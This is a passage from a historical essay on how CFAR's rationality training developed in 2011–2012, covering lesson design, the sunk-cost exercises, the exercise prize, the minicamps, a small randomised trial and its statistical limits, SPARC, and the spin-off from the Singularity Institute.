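Murray had hoped to hold several such programs a year if the first went well. The institute never repeated the ten-week format, and its staff do not seem to have explained why in public. Salamon had told Faben that they were running the camp mostly to learn how to run such programs. A long camp is inefficient for that purpose because the staff have to wait months to try a revised course on new people. Several short camps give them several chances, as Vaniver had pointed out.

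Cost probably mattered too. If the Boot Camp cost as much as the Visiting Fellows Program, which Murray had put at about $15,000 a month, ten weeks would have cost roughly $35,000, or about $3,000 per participant. Airfare might have added to that.

Short courses could also reach people who could never have attended the Boot Camp. The reader who asked about it in September had a full-time job and children, and wanted online evening classes. Even a weekend in California was a problem, because the flight would cost $320 to $370, more than he imagined paying for the course. Muehlhauser replied that he, Salamon, Yudkowsky and others were preparing material for a separate rationality organisation, which the Singularity Institute had proposed in its strategic plan that August. They were considering three-hour introductions, weekend camps and online courses. For 2012, *Minicamps on Rationality and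 Awesomeness* offered two camps of three days and one of eight, each for about two dozen people.

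## Rationality dojos, test lessons and exercise prizes

Few LessWrong readers could spend a week in Berkeley, let alone a summer, but many lived near one of the site's local meetups. In November 2011 a reader asked whether anyone had a working rationality dojo, a group that met regularly to practise. Muehlhauser replied that work on curricula was under way.

A commenter suggested three models for a dojo. Trained leaders could run it and award ranks, as martial-arts schools award belts. Local groups could follow general guidelines and fill in the details themselves, or someone could publish a list of exercises for any group. Ranks would require a fair way to judge one person's reasoning, and nobody had found one since Yudkowsky asked for ideas in 2009. With only guidelines, each group would have to invent its own exercises, which turned out to be very hard. Salamon and Yudkowsky concentrated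 on writing exercises.

### How the team wrote a lesson

Salamon and Yudkowsky thought that learning rationality from essays was like learning baseball from essays. They also compared learning rationality to learning algebra, where a student applies one rule, such as x^a × x^b = x^(a+b), to problem after problem until it becomes automatic. They wanted to write the equivalent of the first algebra textbook. They called each lesson a kata. A commenter on *Meetup : [Cambridge] Sunk Cost Kata* explained that a kata is a martial-arts routine for making blocks and strikes instinctive.

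A complete lesson took six steps to write:

1. Choose an important skill and work out what people think while using it.
2. Invent several exercises that make people think that way.
3. Write many examples for each exercise, and any explanations people need.
4. Choose three things for people to do or watch for over the next week.
5. Turn the material into a 90-minute session with slides and illustrated booklets.
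6. Try it on people who don't know the subject, make large changes and try it again.

Writing the examples was a bottleneck. A lesson might need twenty short stories, such as one about a poker player who has already bet $200, and each had to illustrate exactly the intended point. Some people who were good at inventing exercises were not good at writing these stories. The staff noticed that their own reasoning improved when they wrote twenty examples of the same mistake, and concluded that even experienced people needed basic practice.

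Bay Area meetups served as test audiences, and Salamon also tried material on people new to the subject. The team tested lessons on small groups every week and revised them after feedback, according to the February 2012 progress report from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2012). The team was also trying out several potential hires. The institute offered curriculum developers $3,000 a month, which one reader estimated was a third or a quarter of what people with those skills could earn elsewhere.

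### The sunk-cost lesson

The first lesson the team completed was about sunk costs, which Salamon and others had discussed before the Boot Camp. People commit the sunk-cost fallacy when they base decisions on money or effort they can't get back.

Suppose someone has spent $6,000 building a boat, needs another $3,000 to finish it, and could then sell it for $2,000. The builder would lose $6,000 by stopping now and $7,000 by finishing, so they should stop. If the finished boat would sell for $4,000, finishing would reduce the loss to $5,000, so it would be worth doing. The $6,000 is gone either way, so only the remaining cost and the sale price matter.

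During the lesson, a presenter alternated between slides and three-minute practice periods, in which people did as many exercises as they could from a printed booklet. In the first of the five booklets, they decided whether each of several short stories involved a sunk cost and whether anyone was committing the fallacy. In one story, a boy is bored at a baseball game and wants to leave, but his mother, Peggy, objects that the tickets were expensive.

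A later exercise dealt with the wish to avoid admitting a mistake. In its example, someone has bought a year's supply of a peanut butter they have never tried. They would like to believe they cleverly bought good peanut butter in bulk, and would hate to believe they filled a cupboard with something horrible. The answer sheet compared both stories with the "fixed reality" that the peanut butter is either nice or nasty, and that pretending to like it won't bring the money back.

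Participants then put the booklets aside and paired up for the "transfer step", in which they looked for sunk costs in their own past and in decisions they would probably face. The team was still unsure how to organise this step, but it may have been the most important one, since a person who recognises Peggy's mistake on paper can still sit through a dull film because the ticket cost $15.

Readers found faults in the booklets:

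- Sandra is bored with a boyfriend for whom she left her job and moved to New York. The answer sheet called this a fallacy, but a reader pointed out that the story never gives the move as her reason for staying.
- Ellery has slightly burnt some soup and would have to spend $12 to replace it. A reader argued that the $12 was a future cost, so she could reasonably take it into account.
- An example about an iPhone app seemed to imply that one should always be willing to spend another $6,999.99. If the finished app were worth $7,000, that would be correct each time. But a developer who has already made three "final" payments should expect a fourth.

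Faults like these matter in a lesson about noticing mistakes. Someone who trusted the answers might learn to see a fallacy whenever anybody mentions a past expense.

### Lessons for meetups to run themselves

Yudkowsky also tried to write a sunk-cost unit that would teach a meetup group the skill even if the person reading it aloud understood little about rationality. At the time, the team hoped to reach hundreds of thousands of people through clubs and schools, an aim it had mostly dropped by the 2012 camps. This is a demanding way to teach, because someone reading from a script has only the answer sheet to rely on when a student raises the objection about Ellery's soup. An experienced teacher can concede the point and explain the difference.

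The organiser of the *Melbourne practical rationality meetup* (2012) planned to present the existing lesson's slides on 2 March and work through the booklets, which he expected to take an hour at most. A group in the Boston area used the slides and all five booklets, which had passed through at least one other person before reaching the presenter.

The team asked anyone who tested the lesson to collect survey answers from the participants, describe what they had done and report anything that struck them. It doesn't seem to have published the results.

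### Should the tests have come first?

One reader reminded the team that Yudkowsky had once thought they needed a way to test rationality before they wrote exercises, and asked what had changed. Salamon replied that a few people had worked on measures over the summer and that slow progress continued. She and a colleague were trying a daily checklist of habits. She thought writing exercises did not make the lack of measures any worse. She said a dance class had improved her dancing although nobody measured it, and people who took the sunk-cost lesson had begun to notice examples in their own lives.

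The reader answered that martial-arts masters and psychotherapy gurus could say the same, and that beginners trained to notice "post-colonial alienation" would soon notice more of it too. Another commenter defended the lesson, arguing that a sunk cost is well defined, so a tester can check whether someone has identified one correctly. He thought testing whether people had learned the skill would be easier than testing whether it was useful to them.

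The staff could have used the materials they already had to test what people learned, giving them ten new stories before the lesson and ten afterwards, with the fallacy in half of each set. Someone who saw the fallacy everywhere would identify the five real cases but wrongly flag the other five, scoring 50 per cent, no better than guessing. For this test to work, the staff would first have had to correct the answers.

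Usefulness was harder to establish. *Is Sunk Cost Fallacy a Fallacy?*, a literature review from early 2012 that the institute had helped to fund, found few clear signs that sunk costs were a problem. They probably caused trouble in large organisations, but many apparent cases among individuals could be part of a strategy for learning, and others looked like carelessness. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay on the same research, argues that the bias may even help individuals to learn, because a person who gives up at the first disappointment may never discover whether a plan would have worked. The team had chosen a mistake that was easy to define and practise avoiding, but it may not have done its students much harm.

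### Boring booklets and a better game

The booklets also bored people, as Yudkowsky admitted on 29 March 2012 in the Center for Applied Rationality's *SotW* on "Check Consequentialism", the first of his "Skill of the Week" posts. He called exercises of this kind a "dumb thing" he had tried and described the audience as unenthusiastic. He suspected that the exercises were too easy or that people disliked working alone.

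He had recently taught an 80-minute lesson on Bayes's theorem to an audience of mostly programmers and other technical people who had not read the Sequences. Afterwards he worried that they couldn't apply it, and wished he had given them a pamphlet of practice problems. A few days later he watched Critch teach the same theorem to mathematics students in Berkeley without paper exercises.

Critch turned away while a helper touched an object to the back of his neck. The helper said it was either a mobile phone or a pen. From the feel of it, Critch gave odds of 60 to 40 that it was a phone. The helper then asked how likely a phone and a pen were to be red, green or blue. Critch thought a phone was more likely to be one of those colours, and drew rectangles on the board to show the ratio. When he learned that the object was one of them, he raised the odds to 75 to 25. He then turned round and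 saw a blue phone.

By Bayes's theorem, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each possibility. Critch's odds rose from 3:2 to 3:1, so he had in effect treated a phone as twice as likely as a pen to be one of the three colours. The students then played the game in pairs.

Yudkowsky wrote that neither he nor Salamon had thought of an exercise like this, although it seemed embarrassingly obvious afterwards. The team added it to the Bayes lesson at a minicamp, and according to the LessWrong Wiki's *CFAR Exercise Prize*, several participants called it a key moment in their understanding. The game gives people practice with the calculation, but the group would have to record many rounds to find out whether their estimates are good, because a player who says 75 per cent should be right about three times in four.

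### The exercise prize

The team asked LessWrong for more exercise ideas. It offered $50 for each exercise that seemed promising enough to test, whether or not it worked, and another $500 for each one the team adopted. Exercises for local meetups also qualified, as did good ways to check whether someone had learned a skill.

Rice's timeline dates the prize to 29 March, the day of the first Skill of the Week post, but the team probably didn't offer money until the second post, on 3 April. In a comment on the second post, the team promised "retroactive awards" for any suggestion from the first post that it tried. Elsewhere, a team member told a reader that "not offering money wasn't working".

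Entrants had to propose an exercise the team could run. "Figure out a way to get people to think about consequences" would not win a prize. An eligible entry might describe Paul, who is three years into a four-year doctorate in obscure Egyptian poetry. Participants would write what finishing would take (one more year of work) on one line and the benefit (a 3 per cent chance of a badly paid teaching job) on another. But the team warned that it probably wouldn't test another solo writing exercise if it had something more sociable to try. If a second reader turned the idea into a game for two, that reader and the original entrant would share the prize.

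Some readers worried that cash would make people less creative, citing psychological experiments that had found this effect. Others replied that those experiments offered money to people already working on a task, while this prize was meant to get people to start. *The efficiency of prizes*, a LessWrong post written in response, quoted a study of InnoCentive, a website where companies offer rewards for solutions to scientific problems. Its users had solved nearly 30 per cent of several hundred problems, most of which the companies' own laboratories had failed to solve, and people from outside the relevant field did especially well. A commenter disliked prizes because most entrants work for nothing, but did not object to this one, which required little work and paid for every idea that was tested.

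InnoCentive's sponsors could generally tell whether a solution worked, but the team had no such test for its exercises. Its only stated criteria were "Looks good enough to try" and "We decide to keep it", so an amusing exercise could win $550 even if it taught nothing.

### Checking consequences

The skill in Yudkowsky's first request was the habit of asking what good future events an action will cause. Someone who is continuing a doctorate only to avoid wasting the years already spent should find that they can't name any. But they may answer, "My work won't have been wasted," so Yudkowsky suggested also asking when the benefit would occur and how long it would last. A higher salary begins after graduation and may last for decades, but "not having wasted three years" doesn't occur at any particular time.

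A commenter who had struggled over whether to leave a Harvard doctoral program objected that regret is a real consequence. Yudkowsky agreed, provided that people estimate the regret honestly. Someone who expects to feel sick for three days about leaving can weigh those days against the work still needed for the degree. The mistake is to treat the discomfort as outweighing everything else.

One reader submitted a game in which a judge leaves the room while the other players decide what to do in several situations. In one, they have driven 45 minutes to a restaurant and discovered that they dislike it. They can wait 25 minutes for a meal that has an 80 per cent chance of being unpleasant, or drive home to leftovers that will certainly be decent. The judge then returns and, without being told about the drive to the restaurant, chooses between a probably unpleasant meal in 25 minutes and a decent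 one in 50. Players score a point if they made the same choice as the judge.

Other readers noticed that the judge also didn't know that the restaurant meal cost money, or that eating it would show whether the place was worth another visit. Someone proposed setting the story on the night before the end of the world, when neither money nor information would matter. The inventor replied that nobody would spend that night trying a new restaurant on the edge of town. After a long discussion involving several people, the inventor moved the story to a holiday in another city.

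### Being specific

Yudkowsky began the second request, the Center for Applied Rationality's *SotW* on "Be Specific", with an event at Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups. When its co-founder Paul Graham asked two entrepreneurs on stage what their dating software did, they answered that it provided "the better connections for people", which would also describe Facebook. Yudkowsky proposed that a description is specific enough when listeners can use it to check a claim for themselves. Another founder kept insisting that his company was better than a competitor, and only near the end explained that his customers could study the behaviour of only those shoppers who had spent more than $200, a claim Graham could have judged immediately.

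Salamon had tried to teach this skill at the earlier camps by naming a category and asking people for examples. The exercise didn't seem to work. Participants did become more specific, but Yudkowsky thought this was because the instructors kept asking them to, and were specific themselves. He concluded that the skill could pass "from master to apprentice" but that nobody yet knew how to teach it through exercises.

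This counted against running dojos from a list. If people learn a skill through repeated correction by someone who already has it, a meetup needs that person more than it needs a booklet.

Several submissions tried to build the correction into a game. In one, a teacher plays a "malicious idiot" who follows instructions as unhelpfully as possible. If the players say to put the pencil in the sharpener and turn the crank, the teacher pushes the side of the pencil against the machine. The players keep revising their instructions until they work. In another game, one person draws a shape, a second describes it in writing, and a third tries to reproduce it from the description. Neither game needs an expert, because everyone can see when the instructions or description fail.

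The Patheos blog post *LessWrong's cutting checks for epistemology drills* (2013) describes another entry, the Monday/Tuesday Game. A player imagines that one of their beliefs is true on Monday and false on Tuesday, then tells the story of each day, beginning with waking up. Someone who believes that a new filing system saves time might describe finding a contract in one minute on Monday and in ten on Tuesday. If the two days are the same, the player may not know what the belief means in practice.

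One commenter thought "be specific" was itself too vague to teach through exercises. The commenter compared it to algebra, where students need to practise something narrower, such as factoring a polynomial, and doubted that sharpening pencils would help anyone explain a business plan.

The third *SotW* request, "Avoid Motivated Cognition", was about rationalising. A reader suggested that pairs discuss a controversial subject and begin every sentence with a disclaimer about their own possible bias. A subject people cared about might have worked better than the artificial arguments used at the 2011 camps.

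The team gave out several prizes, including $50 awards for improvements to other people's suggestions and for ideas that didn't quite work in testing. But the best-documented success was Critch's game, which he had invented for his own students before the prize existed.

### Did this produce a dojo?

By spring 2012, LessWrong groups had one complete lesson and a growing collection of games, so part of the commenter's list of exercises existed. The Melbourne group already met for practical rationality on the first Friday of every month, in a format close to a dojo's. But the group had no trained teachers or ranks, and the team had not shown that people who used its material reasoned better.

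Later attempts elsewhere did not do much better, according to a commenter on *Rationality Dojo*, a LessWrong post about how to run one. The self-described dojos the commenter knew were mostly informal clubs where people came and went, and would-be teachers tried out unfinished ideas on members who weren't very serious. This is one person's impression, but casual attendance would hurt any program that depends on regular practice.

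CFAR itself apparently ran a rationality dojo. Rice's timeline cites an announcement that Salamon posted on 2 October 2014, after the founding period, and no known record shows such sessions in 2012.

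## The camps of 2012 and the first randomised trial

The team tried out its new lessons at three minicamps in the San Francisco Bay Area, on 11–13 May, 22–24 June and 21–28 July 2012. Salamon expected about two dozen people at each, and this time they paid to attend. The instructors were Salamon, Yudkowsky, Galef, Critch, Muehlhauser and Smith, twice as many as led the 2011 minicamp.

In *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, Salamon planned five hours of core sessions a day, mostly exercises, split between morning and evening. The total was 15 hours for a weekend camp and 40 for the eight-day camp, compared with the 48 planned in 2011. She left existential risk, which had its own sessions in 2011, to optional private meetings. She also cut the suggested reading from twenty posts to fifteen and encouraged older people to apply, because she wanted a more varied group. She thought people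 couldn't learn rationality even in a week, but could learn how to keep learning it.

By July the team had tested over 18 hours of lessons, according to *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). The lessons covered weighing evidence with Bayes's theorem, making more accurate predictions, using economics to be more efficient, and using thought experiments to understand one's own motives. This was enough for a weekend camp but less than half of what the eight-day camp needed, so the July participants probably spent many hours on untested material.

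The team was also testing two apps. One trained players to revise their beliefs by the right amount after hearing what other people believed, the skill Salamon had taught with trivia cards at the Boot Camp. The other trained them to match their confidence to their accuracy. An app can store every guess, so it could supply the records that Faben had missed in the card game.

### The value of information

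When a reader asked for an example of an exercise, one of the organisers chose the 2011 class on the value of information. The idea is that information is worth at most the difference between the expected result of learning it before choosing and the expected result of making the best choice now.

Suppose someone can buy a second-hand bicycle for $300. It would be worth $500 to them if it were sound, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the frame has a hidden crack, which would make it worthless.

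- If they buy it without checking, they have a 70 per cent chance of gaining $200 and a 30 per cent chance of losing $300. On average they gain $140 − $90 = $50, so buying is better than walking away.
- If a mechanic can tell them for certain whether the frame is cracked, they will buy only a sound bicycle. They have a 70 per cent chance of gaining $200 and otherwise lose nothing, for an average gain of $140.

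The mechanic's answer is therefore worth $90, so a $40 inspection is a good purchase. If the mechanic notices only half of all cracks, the answer is worth $45, and the inspection is barely worth buying. An answer that could not change the decision, such as the year the bicycle was made, is worth nothing.

The value also depends on how often the choice comes up. Someone who learns to spot cracks and buys one bicycle in five years gains $90 from the skill in that time. A dealer who buys fifty such bicycles a year gains $4,500 a year.

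This is a skill of instrumental rationality, but it depends on epistemic rationality, because a person who does the arithmetic correctly will still choose badly if they estimate the risk poorly. If only 5 per cent of such bicycles have cracks, the inspection is worth $15 and the buyer should not pay $40 for it.

### "Self-help seminar"

Salamon opened her notice with a 2011 participant's recommendation of the camp to anyone looking for "superpowers", and ended it with several long testimonials. This worried even a reader who expected to apply and thought a friend had visibly improved at the 2011 camp. The reader would not have felt comfortable showing the notice to anyone outside LessWrong, because asking people for money and then putting them through an intensive programme could remind outsiders of a multilevel marketing seminar or a Christian retreat. The reader suggested publishing a breakdown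 of the costs, a specific exercise and a provisional timetable, so that participants would not have to convince their families that the camp wasn't "an obviously cultish thing".

Another reader said more bluntly that the camp sounded like an ordinary self-help scam. A third said it was hard for outsiders to tell the difference because good self-help courses and fraudulent ones teach many of the same basics, and because the people who attend are bad judges of the effects, especially just afterwards. They want to justify the money and effort they have spent, and they do not want to be disloyal to their new friends, even in their own minds.

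Someone else asked whether there was any evidence for the camp that a Christian retreat could not also produce. A 2011 participant replied with several personal changes, including a new ability to ask women out, but admitted that someone returning from a religious retreat might report the same thing in different words. Another participant, who had flown in from Europe, compared the camp to an academic summer school. He thought the important difference from a Christian camp was that most of what the instructors taught was correct, and he advised people to read the instructors' posts on LessWrong and decide whether they had anything to learn from them. Reading the posts is a reasonable way to judge the content, but correct content does not guarantee that a week of exercises will change anyone's behaviour.

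Salamon accepted part of the criticism. She replied that the camp was "kind of" a standard workshop, like one on public speaking, Italian cooking or self-help, except that it taught Bayesian mathematics, microeconomics and the science of common human errors. She wondered whether the testimonials and survey figures had misled people. She had meant them to show only that earlier participants, who were much like her readers, had enjoyed the camp. She advised anyone who wanted proof that it would change their life to wait for a later year, and warned that the team might never have such proof.

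She also offered to give the email addresses of past participants to anyone who seriously wanted to survey them and publish the answers. This would have let a critic write the questions and hear from people who had not volunteered a testimonial, though the answers would still have been self-assessments without a comparison group. No such survey seems to have appeared.

### Ratings from May and a betting game in July

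When the staff asked participants in the May camp if they were glad they had come, the average answer was 9.4 out of 10, almost the same as the 9.3 from 2011. A few participants could still have been unhappy. For example, if 22 people answered 10 and two answered 3, the average would be 9.4.

Because ratings at their test sessions hardly varied, the organisers had asked LessWrong for a remedy. A reader suggested the Net Promoter Score, which companies use to measure customer satisfaction. Customers rate from zero to ten how likely they are to recommend something, and the company subtracts the percentage who answer 6 or below from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. The reader argued that a 6, which sounds acceptable, often comes from someone who will not return. The score would reveal the two unhappy participants, but it would still measure satisfaction rather than learning.

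A freelance writer who attended in July said she now wrote blog posts in about half the time, although she had filled the hours she saved with other tasks and was as stressed as before. She already knew some of the material from the Sequences, and most valued learning to recognise when to use it. A general resolution to think about fungibility had done her little good, and she found it more useful to treat a particular thought, such as "I wish I didn't need to do this, but I have no choice", as a reminder. This was close to the "transfer step" in the sunk-cost lesson, where participants looked for examples in their own lives.

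The July group also played a week-long betting game in which people wrote down probabilities for claims. One claim was that a certain instructor would be thrown into the swimming pool by noon on Tuesday. The writer and some others planned to bet on it and then throw him in, and they agreed to throw in anyone in their group who backed out. The game was popular, but winnings don't measure how well players predict when players can bring about the events they bet on.

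### Admitting people at random

In 2011 the staff had compared participants with applicants they had rejected, so the two groups differed from the start. In 2012 they randomly assigned some of the applicants, admitting 15 and keeping 17 as controls who did not attend. *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* links the study to the June camp, while CFAR's later accounts refer to the summer camps in general.

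Random admission removes the staff's preferences from the comparison. The two groups can still differ, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

Both groups answered an online survey before the camps and again about a year later. They also asked friends to fill in a survey about them, as a check on flattering self-descriptions. Before the camps, the staff interviewed both groups about intellectual topics and scored the interviews for epistemic rationality. The scores proved unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so the staff did not repeat the interviews afterwards, which left the trial without its most direct measure of how well people formed beliefs.

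The staff also surveyed other people who attended that summer and a comparison group from LessWrong. These groups added respondents but had the same weakness as the 2011 comparison.

CFAR reported the main results in December 2013, in an appeal for donations.

| Outcome | Difference after about a year |
|---|---|
| Income | No visible improvement |
| Happiness | No visible improvement |
| Exercise | No visible improvement |
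| Emotional stability | Improvement, p = .002 |
| General self-efficacy | Improvement, p = .007 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the camp had no effect. Two questions measured emotional stability, one about handling stress well and one about getting nervous easily. Self-efficacy is a person's confidence that they can solve problems if they make the effort. CFAR mentioned many more negative results and promised to publish the details soon.

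One reader, who had attended a camp, had never expected a weekend to raise anybody's income or happiness within a year. Another had expected CFAR at least to get people to exercise more, and asked why it had measured these outcomes if it did not expect to change them. Salamon replied that the staff had known the trial was too small to settle much. She said they had asked many questions to find out which deserved a more careful test later, and had expected most of the answers to be negative.

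That is a sensible use of a pilot, but readers need the full list of questions to interpret the two successes. CFAR had still not published the list when its researcher Keys reported on a larger group in *2015 Longitudinal Study* (2015). A member of the 2012 control group complained that the missing results made him trust the new ones less. A staff member agreed that the team should have published them, and said it had considered the trial too small to be informative.

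### What 32 people can show

Suppose incomes among the applicants had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, of $40,000. Even if the camp did nothing, chance would make the average incomes of the two groups differ. The typical size of this accidental difference, the standard error, is

$40,000 × √(1/15 + 1/17) ≈ $14,000.

Researchers usually ignore a difference of less than about two standard errors, which here is $28,000. A camp that raised incomes by that much would pass this test only about half the time, because luck would reduce the observed difference as often as it increased it. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, a camp would have to raise incomes by about 2.8 standard errors, or $40,000 a year.

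The same calculation shows how slowly larger groups help.

| People in each group | Effect with an 80% chance of detection, in standard deviations | Same effect in income |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 17 | 1.0 | $40,000 |
| 50 | 0.56 | $22,000 |
| 200 | 0.28 | $11,000 |
| 600 | 0.16 | $6,500 |

The survey from before the camps slightly improves the chance of detecting an effect, because the staff could compare each person's answers before and after. For a stable trait, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two surveys, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect falls from 1.0 standard deviation to about 0.6, which is still a large change to expect from a few days of teaching.

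CFAR called the negative results "non-negligible evidence of absence", which seems fair. They suggest that the camps did not transform the typical participant, but they cannot rule out a modest benefit.

The two positive results need just as much caution. Keys pointed out that a small trial with many outcomes is more likely to produce false positives and tends to exaggerate the effects it finds. If the survey measured thirty unrelated outcomes and the camp affected none of them, there would be a 19 per cent chance of at least one result with p = .007 or lower, and about a 6 per cent chance of at least one with p = .002 or lower.

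His later study suggests how much exaggeration there may have been. Among 135 people who attended workshops in 2014 and 2015, self-efficacy rose by 0.16 standard deviations and emotional stability by 0.13. In a simple comparison of groups of 15 and 17, an effect of 0.16 would have only about a 7 per cent chance of reaching significance, and only if luck inflated it to about 0.7. To detect it reliably, the team would have needed some 600 people in each group, and teaching one such group would have taken about 25 camps of two dozen people. The later study had no control group, so even these small increases may have been partly due to other causes.

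Random admission also does not correct for participants learning which answer sounds best. Someone who has spent a weekend hearing that they can solve most problems with enough effort may agree with that statement a year later without solving any more of them, and the control group has not had the same encouragement. The friends' surveys could have helped detect this, but CFAR did not mention them in its summary of the results.

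### A camp for young mathematicians

The minicamp participants were mostly adults who already read LessWrong. In August the team tried a different audience at the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a free camp for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability. According to Rice's timeline, it ran from 6 to 13 August.

Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, was one of the main organisers. He was also a research associate of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) records that the institute's staff were working on the camp with him by April.

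Critch later explained the idea behind the camp in *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*. He thought mathematically gifted young people often never gain the confidence to apply their analytical skills to their own lives or to the wider world. He considered this a serious loss because intuition handles large problems badly. One reason is scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a problem that affects two thousand people as about one that affects two hundred thousand. Careful thought can correct for this, and he wanted the best analytical thinkers to help.

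The organisers filled the places by writing directly to students they wanted. Most of those they admitted had finished in the top 50 of the USA Math Olympiad or done equally well in a similar contest. A LessWrong reader pointed out that three of the seven best-known mathematics camps would still be running when SPARC began, so it would lose some suitable students. Another doubted that a new camp was needed, because established camps had excellent teachers and more money, and the team could approach their students when they were a little older. An organiser answered that those camps did not teach the same subjects or put the students in touch with the team.

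In *sparc 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Critch listed three aims that he wanted to keep from the first year:

- Mathematical tools for judging large decisions, such as basic machine learning and ways to compare charities or public policies.
- Noticing common biases in decisions, for example when choosing a career.
- Personal and social skills for working in a team, including good work habits and feeling comfortable with strangers.

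In MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Christiano described the camp's content as a roughly even mix of LessWrong-style rationality and the technical foundations of reasoning with probabilities. He said the students were enthusiastic and received the camp about as well as people received CFAR's other programmes. He hoped the camp would help CFAR learn how to reach a wider audience.

The camp showed that the material could interest teenagers the team had chosen for their mathematical ability, not for their knowledge of the Sequences. It was a narrow test of who could learn the material, since these students pick up almost any technical subject quickly. Christiano was also judging a camp he had helped organise, and nobody seems to have published a test of what the students learned. Critch expected to change the curriculum "quite a bit" for 2013.

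### Rationality for entrepreneurs

From 16 to 18 November, CFAR held a workshop for ambitious and fairly successful people who liked analytical thinking, whether or not they had heard of LessWrong. It was mainly for entrepreneurs, but CFAR also invited programmers, managers and people from finance. It cost much more than the earlier camps, and some participants' employers paid.

CFAR planned a day on understanding the world, one on understanding oneself and one on "the big picture". Each session had only six participants, which made it easier for an instructor to correct each person. Yudkowsky had come to think that people learned to be specific through such correction. Because the sessions were so small, the instructors repeated each one several times a day, and they kept mixing the groups so that everyone would meet. CFAR also promised extensive help afterwards in applying the lessons at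 work.

There was some reason to expect business people to benefit. The head of the company Draftable, who attended in July, realised afterwards that his employees were spending time on the wrong things because he had not planned in enough detail, and said he fixed this immediately. A manager who plans better can improve a whole team's work, and colleagues can see whether that happens.

The new audience also gave the team reason to teach different things. CFAR later found it easier to write lessons on planning and productivity than on forming accurate beliefs. People seldom feel they need better beliefs unless they are working on an obscure problem with little data, and there was more existing advice on productivity to draw on. The team discarded more than a dozen versions of its Bayes class before it was satisfied with one. A workshop for busy professionals could easily drift towards the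 instrumental half of the subject, as the 2011 participant who found the social training most useful had feared.

CFAR does not seem to have published separate results for November. At the end of 2013 it acknowledged that its first workshops had worked only for people who had already read the Sequences. It reported that smart, analytical newcomers were now generally happy with the course, and gave a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher as examples. This supports the decision to look beyond LessWrong, although it shows only that newcomers liked the course.

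### A participant returns

In May 2013 a nursing student who had attended the first 2012 camp came back as a volunteer and compared the two camps. The student had doubted from the beginning that a few days could change anyone's life much. Years of nursing training had improved their social skills and their reactions under pressure, but only by putting them in the same situations again and again.

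The student left the 2012 camp exhausted, with a list of thirteen goals for the year. They achieved four completely and five partly. This record is more useful than a rating because the student wrote the goals down beforehand. However, nobody knows how many they would have achieved without the camp. During a difficult placement in intensive care, the student never opened the workshop notes, and later thought that reading them would have helped.

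The main complaint about 2012 was that the instructors presented ideas much faster than anyone could absorb them. For example, they made having a personal productivity system seem admirable but didn't teach much about how to build one. Some people found rejection therapy very unpleasant. There was little time to be alone, which was hard on introverts. Participants kept in touch through group calls, but after a year only six were still taking part, a loss of 75 per cent.

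By 2013 CFAR had ordered the classes so that each built on the last, and they started and finished on time. It had replaced rejection therapy with a gentler exercise and begun to follow up with participants for six weeks. The student thought the new workshop was about ten times better. Another person who attended in both years agreed that keeping to the timetable made a big difference.

The student knew both versions well, but was not a neutral judge. They had liked the camp enough to give up four weeks of hospital shifts to return to California, and they were now helping to run it. Some lessons may also have seemed clearer because the student was hearing them for the second time. CFAR's staff also thought the workshops had improved greatly since the randomised trial. If so, the trial had measured a course that CFAR no longer taught. The student was unsure whether to recommend going at once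 or waiting another year for a better workshop.

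## How the project became a separate nonprofit

Salamon later recalled that the rationality team was still legally part of the Singularity Institute at the time of the 2012 minicamps. A separate corporation had existed on paper since the previous summer, but it took about seventeen months to become an independent organisation with its own name, website and fundraising.

### The Feynman Foundation

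According to Rice's timeline, the corporation's articles of incorporation are dated 18 July 2011. The minicamp had ended six weeks earlier, and the Boot Camp was still in session. The articles named the corporation the Feynman Foundation, presumably after the physicist Richard Feynman.

Rice's timeline also gives 26 July 2011 as the date when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, recognised the foundation as a 501(c)(3) charity. This status exempts an organisation from federal income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. But two accounts from July 2012 suggest a later date. MIRI (2012), as the institute now calls itself, told newsletter subscribers that CFAR had "recently" obtained the status, and Muehlhauser wrote the same on LessWrong.

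The two accounts probably refer to different dates. A new American charity usually has three:

- The **state filing** is the day a state office accepts the articles, which brings the corporation into existence.
- The **ruling** is the day the IRS approves the corporation's application for charity status, often months after receiving it.
- The **effective date** is the day from which the exemption counts. If the corporation applies within 27 months of its formation, this is normally the day it was formed.

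An IRS letter written in 2012 could therefore give July 2011 as the start of the exemption. Rice's timeline also gives 26 July as the approval date for the articles, which fits a state filing. The IRS is unlikely to have approved an application within eight days of the date on the articles. A related chronology, *Timeline of the rationality community*, mentions only the filing of paperwork between 18 and 26 July.

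Most likely, the state accepted the articles on 26 July 2011 and the IRS issued its ruling in 2012, shortly before the July newsletter, and made it retroactive to the 2011 date. If so, the founders' corporation was not yet a recognised charity in the summer of 2011.

### The strategic plan

The institute published its strategic plan a month after the date on the articles. Muehlhauser had arrived as an intern in April 2011, and writing the plan was one of his first projects. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he said that he had spent more than a hundred hours on it, working with everyone in the organisation, and that the board had ratified it.

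The Singularity Institute wrote in the plan that it had an opportunity to "spin off rationality training to another organization" and concentrate on Friendly AI research. The corresponding goal, which was vaguer, was to "encourage a new organization" to begin the kind of teaching the institute had offered at the two camps that summer.

The institute's own staff did most of the work, although "encourage" might suggest helping outsiders with a project of their own. The plan set no deadline or budget for the new organisation and put nobody in charge of it. It also left the organisation out of the top priorities for 2011–2012, which were research, outreach and fundraising, better management, and the Singularity Summit.

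The institute intended to remain interested in rationality. In the same plan, it said it needed a larger community of critical thinkers from which to recruit staff and raise money. It wanted somebody else to run the training while it continued to benefit from the results.

### Finding a name and a team

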